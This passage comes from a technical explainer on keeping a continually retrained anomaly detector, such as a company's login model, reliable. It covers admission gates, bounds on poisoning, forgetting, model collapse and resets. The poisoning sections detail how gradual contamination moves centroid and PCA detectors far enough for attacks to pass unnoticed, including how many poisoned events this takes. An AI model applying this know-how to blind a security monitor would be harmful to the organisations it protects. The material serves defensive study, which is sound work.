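Picking examples for variety can concentrate rare contamination. Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, studied banks of small image patches used to find defects in manufactured objects. They added defective images to the training set and then kept 1% of all patches. Random selection kept defective patches in proportion to their numbers. A common alternative, which repeatedly picks the patch farthest from those already chosen, over-represented defective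 patches by a factor of 16 to 41, because a rare defect lies far from everything else. At the top of that range, about 41% of all the defective patches ended up in the bank. A company that kept its most varied log-ins to save space would run the same risk.

They then removed the half of the images that other training images explained worst. This left almost no defective patches in the bank, and accuracy at locating defects rose by an average of 0.4 to 4.3 points, depending on the dataset and encoder. Keeping 80% of the images instead of 50% gave better results in all 12 comparisons, even though the bank was more contaminated in 11 of them.

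An admission rule can therefore be too strict even when it removes the events it should. In the company's logs, the least typical events include the December book-closing as well as the intruder's activity. Comparing each record with the others could also miss an intruder who repeats the same steps every night, because the intruder's records resemble one another and would make each other look normal. The tests on those images did not cover this case.

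### Admission against a frozen reserve

Balachandran's remedy is to decide what may enter the outlier bank without using the bank itself. A frozen snapshot of the detector, a saved copy that no longer learns, scores each event. The program then computes the event's conformal p-value against a frozen reserve of ordinary events. Because neither changes, an earlier mistake cannot make a later one more likely, which removes b from the urn model.

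The quota also has to go, since at 1% contamination it does nearly all the damage. Balachandran replaces it with an absolute threshold on an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 over ordinary events. An ordinary event therefore reaches an e-value of 10 at most one time in ten. The program computes

e = 0.1 × (p-value)^(−0.9)

In a batch of 64, the program admits the largest group of k events in which every e-value is at least 640/k. The 640 is the batch size divided by 0.1, the average share of mistakes the rule allows in a batch. Even if all 64 events pass, each needs an e-value of at least 10, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.6%. If no events are unusual enough, the program admits none.

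Limiting the average share of mistakes per batch is not enough. Suppose a stream has only ordinary events, and a rule admits one event from every tenth batch and nothing from the others. The average share of mistakes per batch is 10%, but every event in the bank is a mistake. The absolute threshold also limits the number of mistakes. With a reserve of 1,500 events, it allows at most 0.62 wrong admissions per batch on average, whatever is already in the bank. This limit holds for 95% of the reserves the operator might have drawn.

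In the main experiments, measured impurity never exceeded 0.111, compared with more than 0.9 for the outlier bank with a quota. Of about 400,000 admissions, 0.2% were mistakes. In the repeat with new seeds, six of 3,840 runs ended with impurity above 0.111, and all six had fewer than ten events in the bank.

The proof guarantees much less than this when outliers are rare. At 1% contamination, a batch of 64 contains 0.64 outliers on average. Even if the program admitted all of them, the theorem would still allow 0.62 mistakes for every 0.64 correct admissions, so 49% of new entries could be mistakes.

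The threshold is also too strict for an isolated outlier to pass. With 1,500 reserve events, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,501 and the largest possible e-value is about 72. For k events to pass together, each needs an e-value of at least 640/k, so at least nine must pass together. A single event could pass only if the reserve had about 17,000 events. With only 300 reserve events, at least 38 of the 64 events in a batch would have to pass together.

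The protected bank did not improve detection either. Balachandran's gated detector ranks events with the frozen score, so its AUROC matches the frozen detector's. It splits its false-alarm allowance between that score and similarity to the bank. The bank's half added nothing to the median detection rate, and the detector caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer outliers than one that used the whole allowance on the frozen score. However, Yang and colleagues found that an outlier bank raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.94 on one image benchmark for outliers very different from the ordinary images. An operator should therefore check that a bank improves detection before building a gate to protect it.

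### Using the gate for a density model

The theorem limits how many ordinary events enter the bank as outliers, but not how many unwanted events enter the training data as ordinary, which is the limit a company training a density model needs.

The company could instead train only on events with a p-value above 1% against the frozen reserve. If ordinary events still resemble the reserve, this would exclude about 1% of them. But a conformal p-value measures how unusual an event would be if it were ordinary, and does not bound how many unwanted events look ordinary. If the frozen snapshot catches 8 of an intruder's 10 daily events, the other 2 enter the training data every day. The company cannot find out from the stream alone how many get through, because it cannot always distinguish contamination from drift in unlabelled data.

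Freezing the score still removes the feedback. The frozen snapshot gives each of the payroll intruder's copies a probability of 0.0001 on the first night and on the three-hundredth, so the copies stay out of training however often they recur. If the company used the current model's score instead, a few copies that got in by accident could raise the probability of later ones until they passed too. Either score would let in an intruder's events if the frozen snapshot gave them ordinary probabilities.

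The frozen rule can also block legitimate learning. After the move to a new document server, the snapshot may reject all the new file paths, and the model would then never learn them. Balachandran's guarantee likewise assumes that current ordinary events resemble the reserve. The experiments met this condition by drawing the reserve from held-out test data. A company that collected its reserve before release could not count on meeting it.

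The company can replace an outdated reserve with recent events that analysts have checked. If it refilled the reserve automatically with events that passed the rule, mistaken admissions could again affect later ones.

None of these experiments used behaviour logs, and Balachandran warns that a and b have to be measured again in each new domain. The company could do this by replaying old logs that include a staged attack. For each admitted event, it would record whether admitting it was a mistake and how impure the training data already was, then fit a line to the results. It should keep the attack's events in their original order, because shuffling would remove the bursts.

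### Evidence from outside the model

Excluding events using information independent of the detector's scores avoids this feedback. *K^4* (2025), which presents a fast log-anomaly detector, recommends leaving out log entries that contain words such as "error" or "fatal", along with the entries around them. It also suggests that people check a few hundred clean sequences by hand. These sequences could stay valid for a long time in systems with stable logs. Keywords would not catch the payroll intruder, whose copies all succeed without errors.

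*LogPurge* (2025) describes a more flexible filter: a language model applies rules about the system to find contaminated parts of a log before training. This filter raised the F1 scores of small detectors by 36% and 84% on two public datasets and by 150% on a private industrial one. The company could write a similar rule that excludes night-time payroll access from training unless a scheduled job explains it.

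Another option is to limit which part of the system the stream can change. The intrusion detector in *ACORN-IDS* (2026) fits its model of normal traffic only to records that people have labelled as clean. Unlabelled traffic changes only the features the model uses, though contamination can still distort those. Across five datasets, the detector's F1 score was on average 62% higher than that of the best earlier unsupervised method that keeps learning.

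Analysts with little time should check the most suspicious events first. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) tested this on reserves that contained some outliers. Removing the highest-scoring events without checking them also removed ordinary events that looked unusual, which made the rest of the reserve too uniform and pushed the false-alarm rate above its target. Their alternative is to have a person label a small number of the highest-scoring events, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. This improved detection while keeping the false-alarm rate within its target, and the gain was largest when the target was low and the reserve contained few outliers.

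The same procedure suits the company's training data. Each day the reversed rule would hold back about 100 ordinary events, plus any of an intruder's events that it caught. Analysts could check 50 of the held-back events and return the harmless ones to training, so the model keeps learning about rare but legitimate work such as the December book-closing.

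## Limiting what slow or deliberate contamination can teach it

An admission rule that judges each event separately can still let a large change through in small steps. Even if the model learns only from events close to those it has already learned from, each one shifts the model slightly, so the next can be slightly further from the original data. The memory banks above went wrong this way by accident, but an intruder can cause the same drift on purpose, so the operator needs to know the worst case as well as the average one.

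### How far small steps can add up

For a simple detector, the worst case can be worked out exactly. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that stores a centre and a radius R. The detector accepts any event within R of the centre and moves the centre a little towards each event it accepts.

Suppose each accepted event x updates the centre c by

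c ← c + (x − c)/n

This is the running mean from the file-transfer example, with a learning rate of 1/n. Since x lies at most R from c, one event moves the centre by at most R/n, and i events move it by at most i·R/n.

If the centre is instead the average of all events so far, starting from n trusted ones, each new event can move it less than the one before. The k-th new event moves the centre by at most R/(n + k), so i new events move it by at most R·ln(1 + i/n) in total. Both results match Kloft and Laskov's theorems.

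A sliding window that drops its oldest event can move faster than i·R/n, because at first the events it drops come from around the old centre, while the new ones can lie at the edge of a circle that has already moved. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) say this rule can be handled much like the fixed weight, but working through the steps gives a worst case about twice as fast in the long run. That fits the earlier comparison, in which a window of N events behaved like a learning rate of 2/N.

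The table gives the fewest contaminated events that could move the centre a given distance when n is 1,000 and no ordinary events arrive in between.

| Shift of the centre | Sliding window | Fixed weight of 1/n | Ever-growing average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 170 | 180 | 200 |
| 1 radius | 690 | 1,000 | 1,720 |
| 2 radii | 1,160 | 2,000 | 6,390 |
| 5 radii | 2,670 | 5,000 | 147,000 |

The growing average is much harder to move a long way, but it gives almost no extra protection against a shift of 0.18 radii. It also gradually stops following real changes in behaviour.

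*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* develops similar estimates of how many contaminated samples it would take to hide a given attack from three other common detectors, including the one-class support vector machine.

### The pull of ordinary events

In practice, ordinary events keep arriving and pull the centre back. Let s be the share of accepted events that are contaminated, and D the distance the centre has moved. A contaminated event pushes the centre out by at most R/n. An ordinary event pulls it back by D/n on average, because ordinary events still cluster around the original centre. The two effects balance when s·R = (1 − s)·D, so the displacement settles at

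D = R · s/(1 − s)

At 5% contamination, the centre moves at most 0.053 radii on average, however long the contamination lasts. Kloft and Laskov prove the same limit.

The calculation assumes that the detector goes on accepting all ordinary events. If the circle moves far enough, some of them fall outside it, the detector stops learning from them, and the pull weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false alarms. When the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the program restores a safe copy of the detector and pauses learning. The average displacement then stays below

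R · (s + α(1 − s)) / ((1 − s)(1 − α))

With 5% contamination and a cap of 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii.

They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 69 attacks of 20 kinds, generated with the security-testing toolkit Metasploit. They set the radius so that 0.1% of ordinary requests fell outside. The attacks fell outside by only 0.06 to 0.18 radii. When contaminated requests were the only new data, replacing at most 35% of a 250-request window was enough to let an attack pass. The centre moved steadily even though that detector dropped the stored request most similar to each new one, a rule that might seem to protect variety.

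When ordinary requests kept arriving, the formula predicted that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15% of traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack it predicted 15.2%, and in a simulation that attack failed at 14% contamination and succeeded at 16%.

Shares this large are hard to reach on a busy website but easier on a single account. If the company kept a separate centre for each employee, and an intruder added 20 events a day to an account that normally has 40, s would be one third. The limit would then be half a radius, nearly three times the distance of the farthest attack in the web tests.

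These bounds also depend on the detector's simple shape. A circle of fixed size has to stop accepting some old behaviour when it moves to accept new behaviour, so false alarms can reveal the movement. A flexible density model can learn a new pattern while keeping the old ones. The payroll intruder's copies, which make up 0.2% of the company's events, would move a single centre by at most 0.002 radii, but the density model could learn them without any rise in false alarms. A cap on false alarms would therefore not have prevented that learning.

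### Gradual contamination of a network detector

*Antidote* (2009), by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, examined a detector for floods of traffic on Abilene, a nationwide US research network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on the network's 54 links mostly rose and fell together, so four such directions described most of it. The anomaly score was based on how much of the traffic those four directions left unexplained.

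The researchers assumed that the detector was retrained each week on the previous week's traffic, with any detected anomalies removed. They simulated an adversary who adds traffic along one route before flooding it. PCA is fitted to variance, which squares each deviation, so bursts of extra traffic have a large effect on the model. After retraining, the detector treats large swings on that route as normal and is more likely to miss the flood.

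In an earlier short paper, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported that the detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. After one week of contamination that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, it missed 24%. When the added traffic instead grew slowly, by 5% a week, it missed half of the floods after three weeks. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared growth rates from 1% to 15% a week. Slower growth took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

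The proposed remedy replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median, which a few extreme values barely change. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared the two detectors over all 144 routes. They performed similarly on clean data, but with 10% extra traffic the original became much worse at separating floods from ordinary traffic, while the robust version became only slightly worse. The robust version also needed a new alarm threshold, because the old formula would have flagged too much normal traffic.

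### Why industrial detectors were harder to shift

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, got a more reassuring result with autoencoders, neural networks trained to compress and reconstruct their input. A large reconstruction error raises an alarm. They retrained the detectors on new data that had raised no alarm, and assumed an adversary who knew everything about the model and could falsify sensor readings.

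Their main test used records from a small water-treatment plant built for research, with ten attacks that falsify sensor readings. Two search algorithms looked for contaminated data that would hide each attack without causing false alarms on clean data. Neither algorithm could hide any attack at full size. Four attacks could be hidden after the researchers scaled them down, but one of those was already too small to raise an alarm, and a stricter threshold stopped it. Adding two related sensors or controls to the model stopped the other three.

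Physical constraints explain much of the difference. The level in a water tank depends on the flow in and out, so a false level has to be consistent with several other readings. Extra network traffic is real, so nothing else has to change to make it plausible. Kravchik and Shabtai also suggest that their small networks had too few parameters to learn a false pattern without making errors on clean data. PCA was more exposed because it gives the largest deviations the most weight. Many of the plant attacks also pushed a sensor far beyond its normal range, whereas the network adversary only had to make one route's traffic look more variable.

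The plant result is also weaker evidence than Kloft and Laskov's bounds, since a failed search does not prove that no harmful sequence exists. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues later added more datasets and a simulated chemical plant in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022). They concluded that contamination could be effective against such detectors, although a plant whose controls react to false readings was harder to attack.

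Log-in records, like network traffic, lack the physical constraints of a water tank, so no physical law stops an account from opening one more payroll file each night. The company can add some of the missing constraints by modelling log-ins together with door-badge records and scheduled jobs, so that a night-time session without a badge entry still looks unusual.

### Recent tests

There is still little research on this problem. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that researchers in that field have directly studied contaminated training data much less than attacks that evade a finished detector.

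A frozen reference model does not reliably catch deliberate contamination. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) used one to screen new training data for models that predict the movements of simulated robots. In one task, the screen's AUROC was 0.86 against crude contamination but 0.51, close to guessing, against stealthy contamination.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the damage instead of trying to recognise the bad events. The paper calculates an upper bound on the harm adversaries can do if they watch the model and adapt after every update. So far this works for estimating a mean and for simple linear classifiers. One defence the paper analyses is regularisation, which pulls the model towards a fixed value at each step.

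In the centroid example, that fixed value could be the frozen snapshot's centre. If the pull has strength σ relative to the learning rate, the displacement settles at R·s/(1 − s + σ). With 5% contamination and σ = 1, the displacement falls from 0.053 to 0.026 radii, but the same pull also limits legitimate learning, so the model follows a real change in ordinary behaviour only half of the way. Bose and colleagues choose the strength by weighing accuracy on clean data against the worst-case bound.

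### Choosing the limits

The company can combine several limits, each of which slows or blocks some legitimate learning.

**A cap on how much training data each source can supply limits its influence.** To keep the displacement below 0.05 radii, contaminated events must make up less than 4.8% of those accepted. If no account may supply more than 1% of the training data, an intruder would need five accounts to exceed 4.8%. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes a related defence for a model of which programs launch which others. Many computers contribute local models, and the system discards suspicious ones before combining the rest.

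For a flexible model, the cap also has to apply within each kind of event, because the payroll intruder supplies few events overall but every case of night-time payroll copying. The company could require several accounts to show a new pattern before the model learns it. That would also keep the model from learning legitimate work that only one person does, so analysts would need to approve such work by hand.

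**Robust estimates, such as the median, limit the effect of extreme values.** If 5% of file transfers lie 40 standard deviations above the mean, they raise the mean by 2 standard deviations and the median by only 0.07. The gain is smaller when an admission rule already rejects extreme events. If the rule keeps contaminated transfers to at most 2.33 standard deviations above the current mean, the mean settles only 0.12 standard deviations too high. When transfers follow a normal curve, the median needs about 57% more data than the mean for the same precision. Robust estimates suit quantities such as transfer size, but they ignore small groups of events, whether these come from an intruder or from the finance team's December routine.

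**The program can cap the model's total movement from a frozen snapshot.** A cap of 0.05 radii would have kept all 20 kinds of attack in the web tests outside the circle, because the nearest was 0.06 radii away. But in the file-transfer example, where the alarm sits 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, ordinary drift would reach that cap in about 117 transfers, a little more than a day. The company would have to choose a looser cap or accept frequent reviews. When the model reaches the cap, learning should pause until an analyst has examined the change. If the program automatically took a new snapshot each month instead, the cap would limit only each month's movement, and the centre could move 0.6 radii in a year.

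For a neural density model, the company should measure changes in the probabilities rather than the weights. The average change over all events would be very small in the payroll case, but a separate limit for each kind of sensitive event would catch it. For example, learning could pause if the probability of repeated payroll copying rose to more than ten times its value in the snapshot. These limits protect only the kinds of event that someone has listed.

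**Delaying learning until review.** Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back from the model, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. A longer delay, such as the one weekly retraining provides, helps analysts remove an intruder's events before the model learns from them, but delay alone does little. The Abilene detector retrained only once a week and left out the anomalies it had caught, yet gradual contamination still worked. Reviewers also need to compare new data with a trusted period from before the changes began. In the three-week case, the added traffic grew by only 5% each week, so a reviewer who compared each week only with the one before would have seen little change.

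## Updating the model without losing what it knew

Training on well-chosen events can still erase earlier knowledge, and the log loss itself contributes to this. Probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of what happens in June lowers the probability of everything else, including the finance team's December book-closing. Suppose the company's model were only a table of frequencies in which each new event has a weight of one in a million. There are about 3.3 million events in eleven months. If none of them is a book-closing step, the probability of each such step falls to about 4% of its starting value. A probability that low is reasonable in June but not in December, when the team closes the books again.

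### Why a density model has more to lose

A classifier that labels events as ordinary or suspicious can give the same label even when its probabilities change a lot, such as when its probability for "ordinary" drops from 99% to 60%. A density model has no such margin for error, because its probabilities matter everywhere, not only near a decision boundary.

Neural networks add to the problem because the same weights serve every kind of event. Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DeCoFlow*, study this in normalizing flows built from coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, z₁ and z₂, and changes only the second:

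y₁ = z₁, y₂ = z₂ · exp(s(z₁)) + t(z₁)

Here s and t are small neural networks, and the outputs of s sum to the logarithm of the layer's volume correction. Changing a weight in s therefore changes both where the layer maps a point and how much density the model assigns to it. This can happen to any input, including kinds of data missing from the new batch.

Gaussian mixtures forget less because, as *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (2022) explains, each update usually adjusts only a few of the curves. If no night-shift log-ins arrive, the night-shift curve stays where it is, although its share of the total can still shrink, as in the frequency table.

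### Adding separate modules

Im and colleagues train a flow on one category of product images and then freeze it. For each later category, they train a small set of extra weights and add its outputs to those of s and t. The flow remains valid because a coupling layer is invertible whatever s and t compute. Subtracting t(y₁) from y₂ and dividing the result by exp(s(y₁)) recovers z₂. Reloading a category's weights restores exactly the density the flow had when training on that category ended. Each set adds 2.27 million parameters, about 2.5% of the model.

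In the test, the model learned 15 categories of manufactured objects from photographs, one after another, without access to earlier images. Its average AUROC at the end was 0.984. A method that replays artificial images of earlier categories reached 0.948, and four ordinary detectors trained on the categories in sequence reached 0.596 to 0.708.

None of those four detectors is a flow, so a comparison within the same flow is more informative. Without the paper's other additions, AUROC was 0.841 with a frozen base and 0.681 when training kept changing it. Most of the remaining improvement came from extra coupling layers for each category and from a loss that gives most of its weight to the least probable 2% of image patches.

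The program also chooses which weights to use for each new image by comparing the image with a stored mean and spread for each category. It always chose correctly in these tests, because the categories were far apart. When the researchers deliberately sent 5% of images to the wrong weights, average precision at locating defects fell from 57% to 30%. An accountant's log-ins may resemble an auditor's much more closely than one product resembles another, so wrong choices would be more likely in the company's logs.

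If the program opened a new module whenever events fitted none of the old ones, the payroll intruder's nightly copying could get its own module and look ordinary there. The company should therefore have an analyst approve each new module. It would also have to test the method on its own type of model, since the same combination of a frozen base and added weights reached an AUROC of only 0.68 with an autoencoder.

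### Replaying old events

A simpler remedy is to mix stored old events into each new training batch. *Pseudo-Rehearsal for Continual Learning with Normalizing Flows* (Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2020) calls this close to optimal, because with a very large store it amounts to training on everything at once. But storage and computation usually grow with the number of things to remember. In the product-image tests, a method that stores a selection of old data reached an AUROC of 0.972, close to the 0.984 from separate modules.

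A small random store can still miss rare routines. If the company keeps 10,000 of a year's 3.65 million events and the book-closing involves 500 steps, the store will contain one or two of them. Reserving places for each month or each kind of work would fix that.

Reserved places distort a density model's probabilities, because the model learns the frequencies in its training batches. If book-closing steps make up 5% of every batch, they appear 365 times too often, and the model will overstate their probability. To correct this, the program can give each replayed step 1/365 of the normal weight. It can also give the model the date as an input, so that the model can assign the same step a high probability in December and a low one in June.

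The replayed events must not come from the frozen reserve. Training on the reserve would make its events look more ordinary than new ones, so the conformal p-values would no longer be valid.

Replay also retrains the model on any contamination in the store. Ying and colleagues call this a "discrimination paradox", because a system that could pick out only harmless events to replay would already have solved the detection problem. Their detector for host logs avoids this by using a second score that does not depend on how well the model predicts an event.

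The system marks processes involved in poorly predicted events as anomalous. It also gives everything a suspicion score, which starts at 1 for network connections and 0 for processes and files. Suspicion spreads when a process reads from a connection, writes a file or starts another process. It shrinks by 5% at each step, so it takes at least 14 steps from a connection to fall below 0.5. Anomalous processes with suspicion below 0.5 enter a rehearsal pool. When a later event involves something connected to a process in the pool, the system temporarily links the two, so that the prediction uses information about the old behaviour.

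Without these links, 6% of the system's alarms were real, compared with 43% for the full system. Removing either of the two filters instead of the links lowered the figure to about 10%, so the 43% depends on all three parts. The pool contained no attack processes in five of the six datasets. In the sixth, the logs did not record process creation, so suspicion could not spread properly, and 12 of the pool's 1,504 members belonged to the attack.

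These tests are only indirect evidence about forgetting, because they count false alarms and do not check the model on old behaviour after each update. The suspicion score would also need changing for log-in data, because many legitimate sessions arrive over a network and a network connection is therefore weak evidence about whether a session is harmless.

### Replaying the model's own samples

Privacy rules may prevent the company from keeping old log-ins. It could instead save a copy of the model before each update, generate events from that copy and mix them with the new ones. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Gaussian Mixture Replay* (Pfülb and Gepperth, 2021) does this with a Gaussian mixture. Pomponi and colleagues use a flow to generate internal features for an image classifier.

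Pomponi and colleagues point out that the generator can also forget. The company's generator is the model itself, so as the model forgets a behaviour, that behaviour also becomes rarer in the replayed events.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no events at all. After training on the old data, a program estimates how important each weight θᵢ is, based on how strongly a change to it would alter the model's probabilities. Later training minimises

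loss on new events + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

where θᵢ\* is the old value of the weight, Fᵢ its importance and λ the overall strength of the penalty. This resembles the pull towards a fixed value discussed earlier as a defence against contamination, but here each weight has its own strength.

Marasco, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2026), in *CLeAN*, tested EWC on two sets of network traffic, split into consecutive chunks of up to 500,000 records. EWC was among the least effective methods, and often did no better than training on each new chunk with no protection. They also tested a method that checks each update against stored records and removes the part that would raise the loss on them. Plain replay did best when combined with their own way of scaling the inputs.

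### How input scaling affects forgetting

Marasco and colleagues kept the network and training method fixed and found that changing only how the input features were scaled affected how much the network forgot. Many studies rescale each feature to between 0 and 1 using the smallest and largest values in the whole dataset, which are not available in advance in a live system. A few studies use the range of the current chunk of data instead. A 50 MB transfer then becomes 0.5 in a chunk where the largest transfer is 100 MB, but 0.05 in one where the largest is 1,000 MB. The network receives different inputs for the same behaviour, so what it learned from the first chunk may not apply to the second. An intruder could cause this change in scale with a single very large transfer.

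The paper's method keeps a running average of the smallest and largest values and adds a small learned adjustment. It performed poorly on the first two chunks, then reached the best accuracy of the scaling methods and forgot less than most of them. Models often appeared to forget even less when each chunk was scaled separately. The paper explains that this is because it measures forgetting as the drop from a model's best past accuracy, and a model that never learned much has little accuracy to lose. The company should therefore track both the log loss on old events and how much it has risen.

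Their network is a classifier trained on labelled attacks, so the size of the effect may differ for a density model. Changing the scale causes another problem for densities. If the range grows tenfold, so does the density per scaled unit. Unless the program corrects for this, every anomaly score shifts by 2.3 even if nobody's behaviour has changed. A fixed scale, such as the logarithm of file size, avoids both problems.

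### Which methods need task boundaries

Many of these methods come from research in which data arrive as separate tasks and the program is given the boundaries between them. A log-in stream has no such boundaries, because one department may take weeks to move to a new document server while others carry on as before.

| Method | What the operator keeps | Does it need task boundaries? |
|---|---|---|
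| Separate modules | One set of weights per task | Yes, during training |
| Replay of stored events | A sample of old events | No |
| Links to a rehearsal pool | Past unusual but unsuspicious processes | No |
| Replay of the model's own samples | A saved copy of the model | Depends on the method; the flow of Pomponi and colleagues does |
| Weight penalty | Old weights and their importance | Needs set times to save them |
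| Periodic reset | A frozen snapshot | No |

The weight penalty can follow a fixed schedule, with the company saving the weights at the end of each month. Separate modules also require a way to identify which module each training event belongs to. Pfülb and Gepperth suggest using the mixture's own density estimates to detect a new task, since unfamiliar data receive low density, but an intruder's activity could be mistaken for a new task for the same reason.

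### Training on data the model has shaped

Replaying generated events is one of several ways a model can end up learning from its own output. The detector in Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), *Continual Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trains on new images that its previous version labelled as ordinary or anomalous. The company's model could also shape its data indirectly, for example if staff stopped using a tool because using it kept setting off the alarm.

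A normal curve shows what happens when a model trains only on its own samples. The first curve has a variance of 1, and each round fits a new curve by maximum likelihood to 100 samples from the previous one. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean, which lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the variance shrinks by an average of 1% per round. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. An alarm set to flag the outer 1% of a curve with that variance would flag about 12% of real events, even if the curve's centre had not moved.

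The median variance after 100 rounds is about 13% of the original, lower than the average because the variance happened to grow in a few runs. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at its original value, but the median still falls to about 36%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters, which moves faster when the estimates are biased.

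Keeping the original data nearly stops the variance from shrinking. If every refit uses the 100 original samples and 100 new ones from the latest curve, the expected variance settles at 99.7% of the original samples' variance.

### The dispute over model collapse

Researchers disagree about how far this protection extends to large generative models, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the early positions. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each model on data generated by the previous one, and the models gradually lost information about the real data, which is known as model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) controlled the error by keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. Kazdan and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on such a mixture can still do worse than one trained only on real data.

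Later work has not settled whether real data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training remains stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data stays high. It also cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real data is mixed with generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable without real data and that accumulating real data can reduce it. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse, since an error can stop growing but stay higher than it would be with real data alone.

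*Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) adds that including more models in the training loop can make collapse worse, unless those models were trained beforehand on human-written data and then frozen. Generating replay events from one frozen snapshot is therefore safer than using each month's new model.

The company's stream supplies thousands of real events a day, so the overall share of real data would be high. But the December book-closing produces no real events for the other eleven months, so every training example of it in those months would come from the model. Suppose one book-closing step has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the company replays 10,000 generated events each month. The step has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first month's sample. If the model copies the frequencies in its samples, a step that disappears cannot return, and the chance that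 it has disappeared after eleven monthly updates is about 85%. Storing even a few hundred real book-closing events would prevent this.

### What happens over long runs

Most tests of forgetting are short. The longest come from test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier keeps adjusting to unlabelled images after release. Many adaptation methods, such as Tent, train the classifier to be more confident in its predictions, which can reinforce its mistakes.

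*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested published adaptation methods on streams of 7.5 million images whose distortions change gradually, for example from blur to noise. All but one of the methods eventually became less accurate than a classifier that never adapted. The exception, EATA, also fell below that level with a different type of network. The paper's own method, also called RDumb, uses ETA, a version of EATA without its protection against collapse, and resets the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps.

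| Method | Accuracy, 750,000 images | Accuracy, 7.5 million images (medium difficulty) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA did better than EATA on the shorter stream but collapsed on the longer one. A trial of a few weeks could likewise mislead the company into choosing a method that fails later.

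A density model trained on real events has some protection that these classifiers lack, because the data stream includes the correct answer for each prediction. It loses that protection when it trains on its own samples, or when its current scores are used to choose which events it learns from.

Another common safeguard is to train the adapting model, or student, towards the outputs of a steadier copy called the teacher. The teacher's weights are usually a moving average of the student's. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found that this only delays collapse. If the teacher keeps 99.9% of its weights at each step, the original weights make up less than 1% of it after 5,000 steps. The rest comes from the student, including its errors. The teacher then gives the student worse targets, which causes more errors.

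With one training method, accuracy averaged 7.9% over twenty passes through a set of distorted images, compared with 18.0% for a model that was not adapted. Freezing the teacher raised the average to 31.3%, although after one pass the two versions had been almost level, at 27.3% without freezing and 28.8% with it. With another method, a teacher updated by a slower moving average did better than a frozen one over twenty passes, but had fallen well below it by a hundred passes.

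A frozen teacher also limits useful learning. In one long test, it reduced the accuracy of a strong method called CoTTA from 52.8% to 35.4%. CoTTA was still adapting well at that point, although with every pass it misclassified more of the images that the original model got right.

### When to reset

Press and colleagues found that resets did little harm to accuracy because the classifier relearned quickly. Its accuracy peaked about 200 steps after each reset and then declined slowly. In their tuning test, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with one every 2,000, but only 42.1% with one every 125.

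A fixed schedule works less well when changes come at irregular times. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset when the classifier's predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than usual. They reset only the layers nearest the output, and reset more of them when the concentration is stronger. On the hardest of the long streams, the ROID method reached 12.5% accuracy without resets, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with their resets. When the distortions lasted for random lengths of time, fixed resets slightly reduced ROID's accuracy, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while their method raised it to 21.6%. Several other methods published between 2022 and 2025 still collapsed on the hardest stream. *RDumb++* also replaces the fixed schedule, and resets based on measures of drift.

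In a log-in stream, concentrated predictions are a less reliable warning, because a scheduled job that opens thousands of files can also cause them. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did no harm in their tests, but their classifiers relearned quickly, and the company's model might not. If file transfers had grown by 3 standard deviations since release, each reset would bring back the old mean, and the model would need more than three days to catch up, as in the earlier example of a sudden change. With monthly resets, it would spend about a tenth of its time catching up.

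The company can avoid most of this by resetting a copy that is not in service. It would load the release snapshot into the copy, train the copy on stored events that analysts have cleared, including last December's book-closing, and put it into service only after it has caught up. This also removes any contamination the old model absorbed since release, provided the stored events are free of it. The company will still need to check the new model's probabilities and coverage before anyone relies on them.

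## Recalibrating after each update

An alarm threshold is valid only for the model whose scores the company used to set it. Even if a retrained model predicts events better, it may spread its probabilities differently, so the old threshold may flag more or less than the intended 1% of ordinary events. Experiments with language models show that this effect can be large.

### Coverage can fall while accuracy holds

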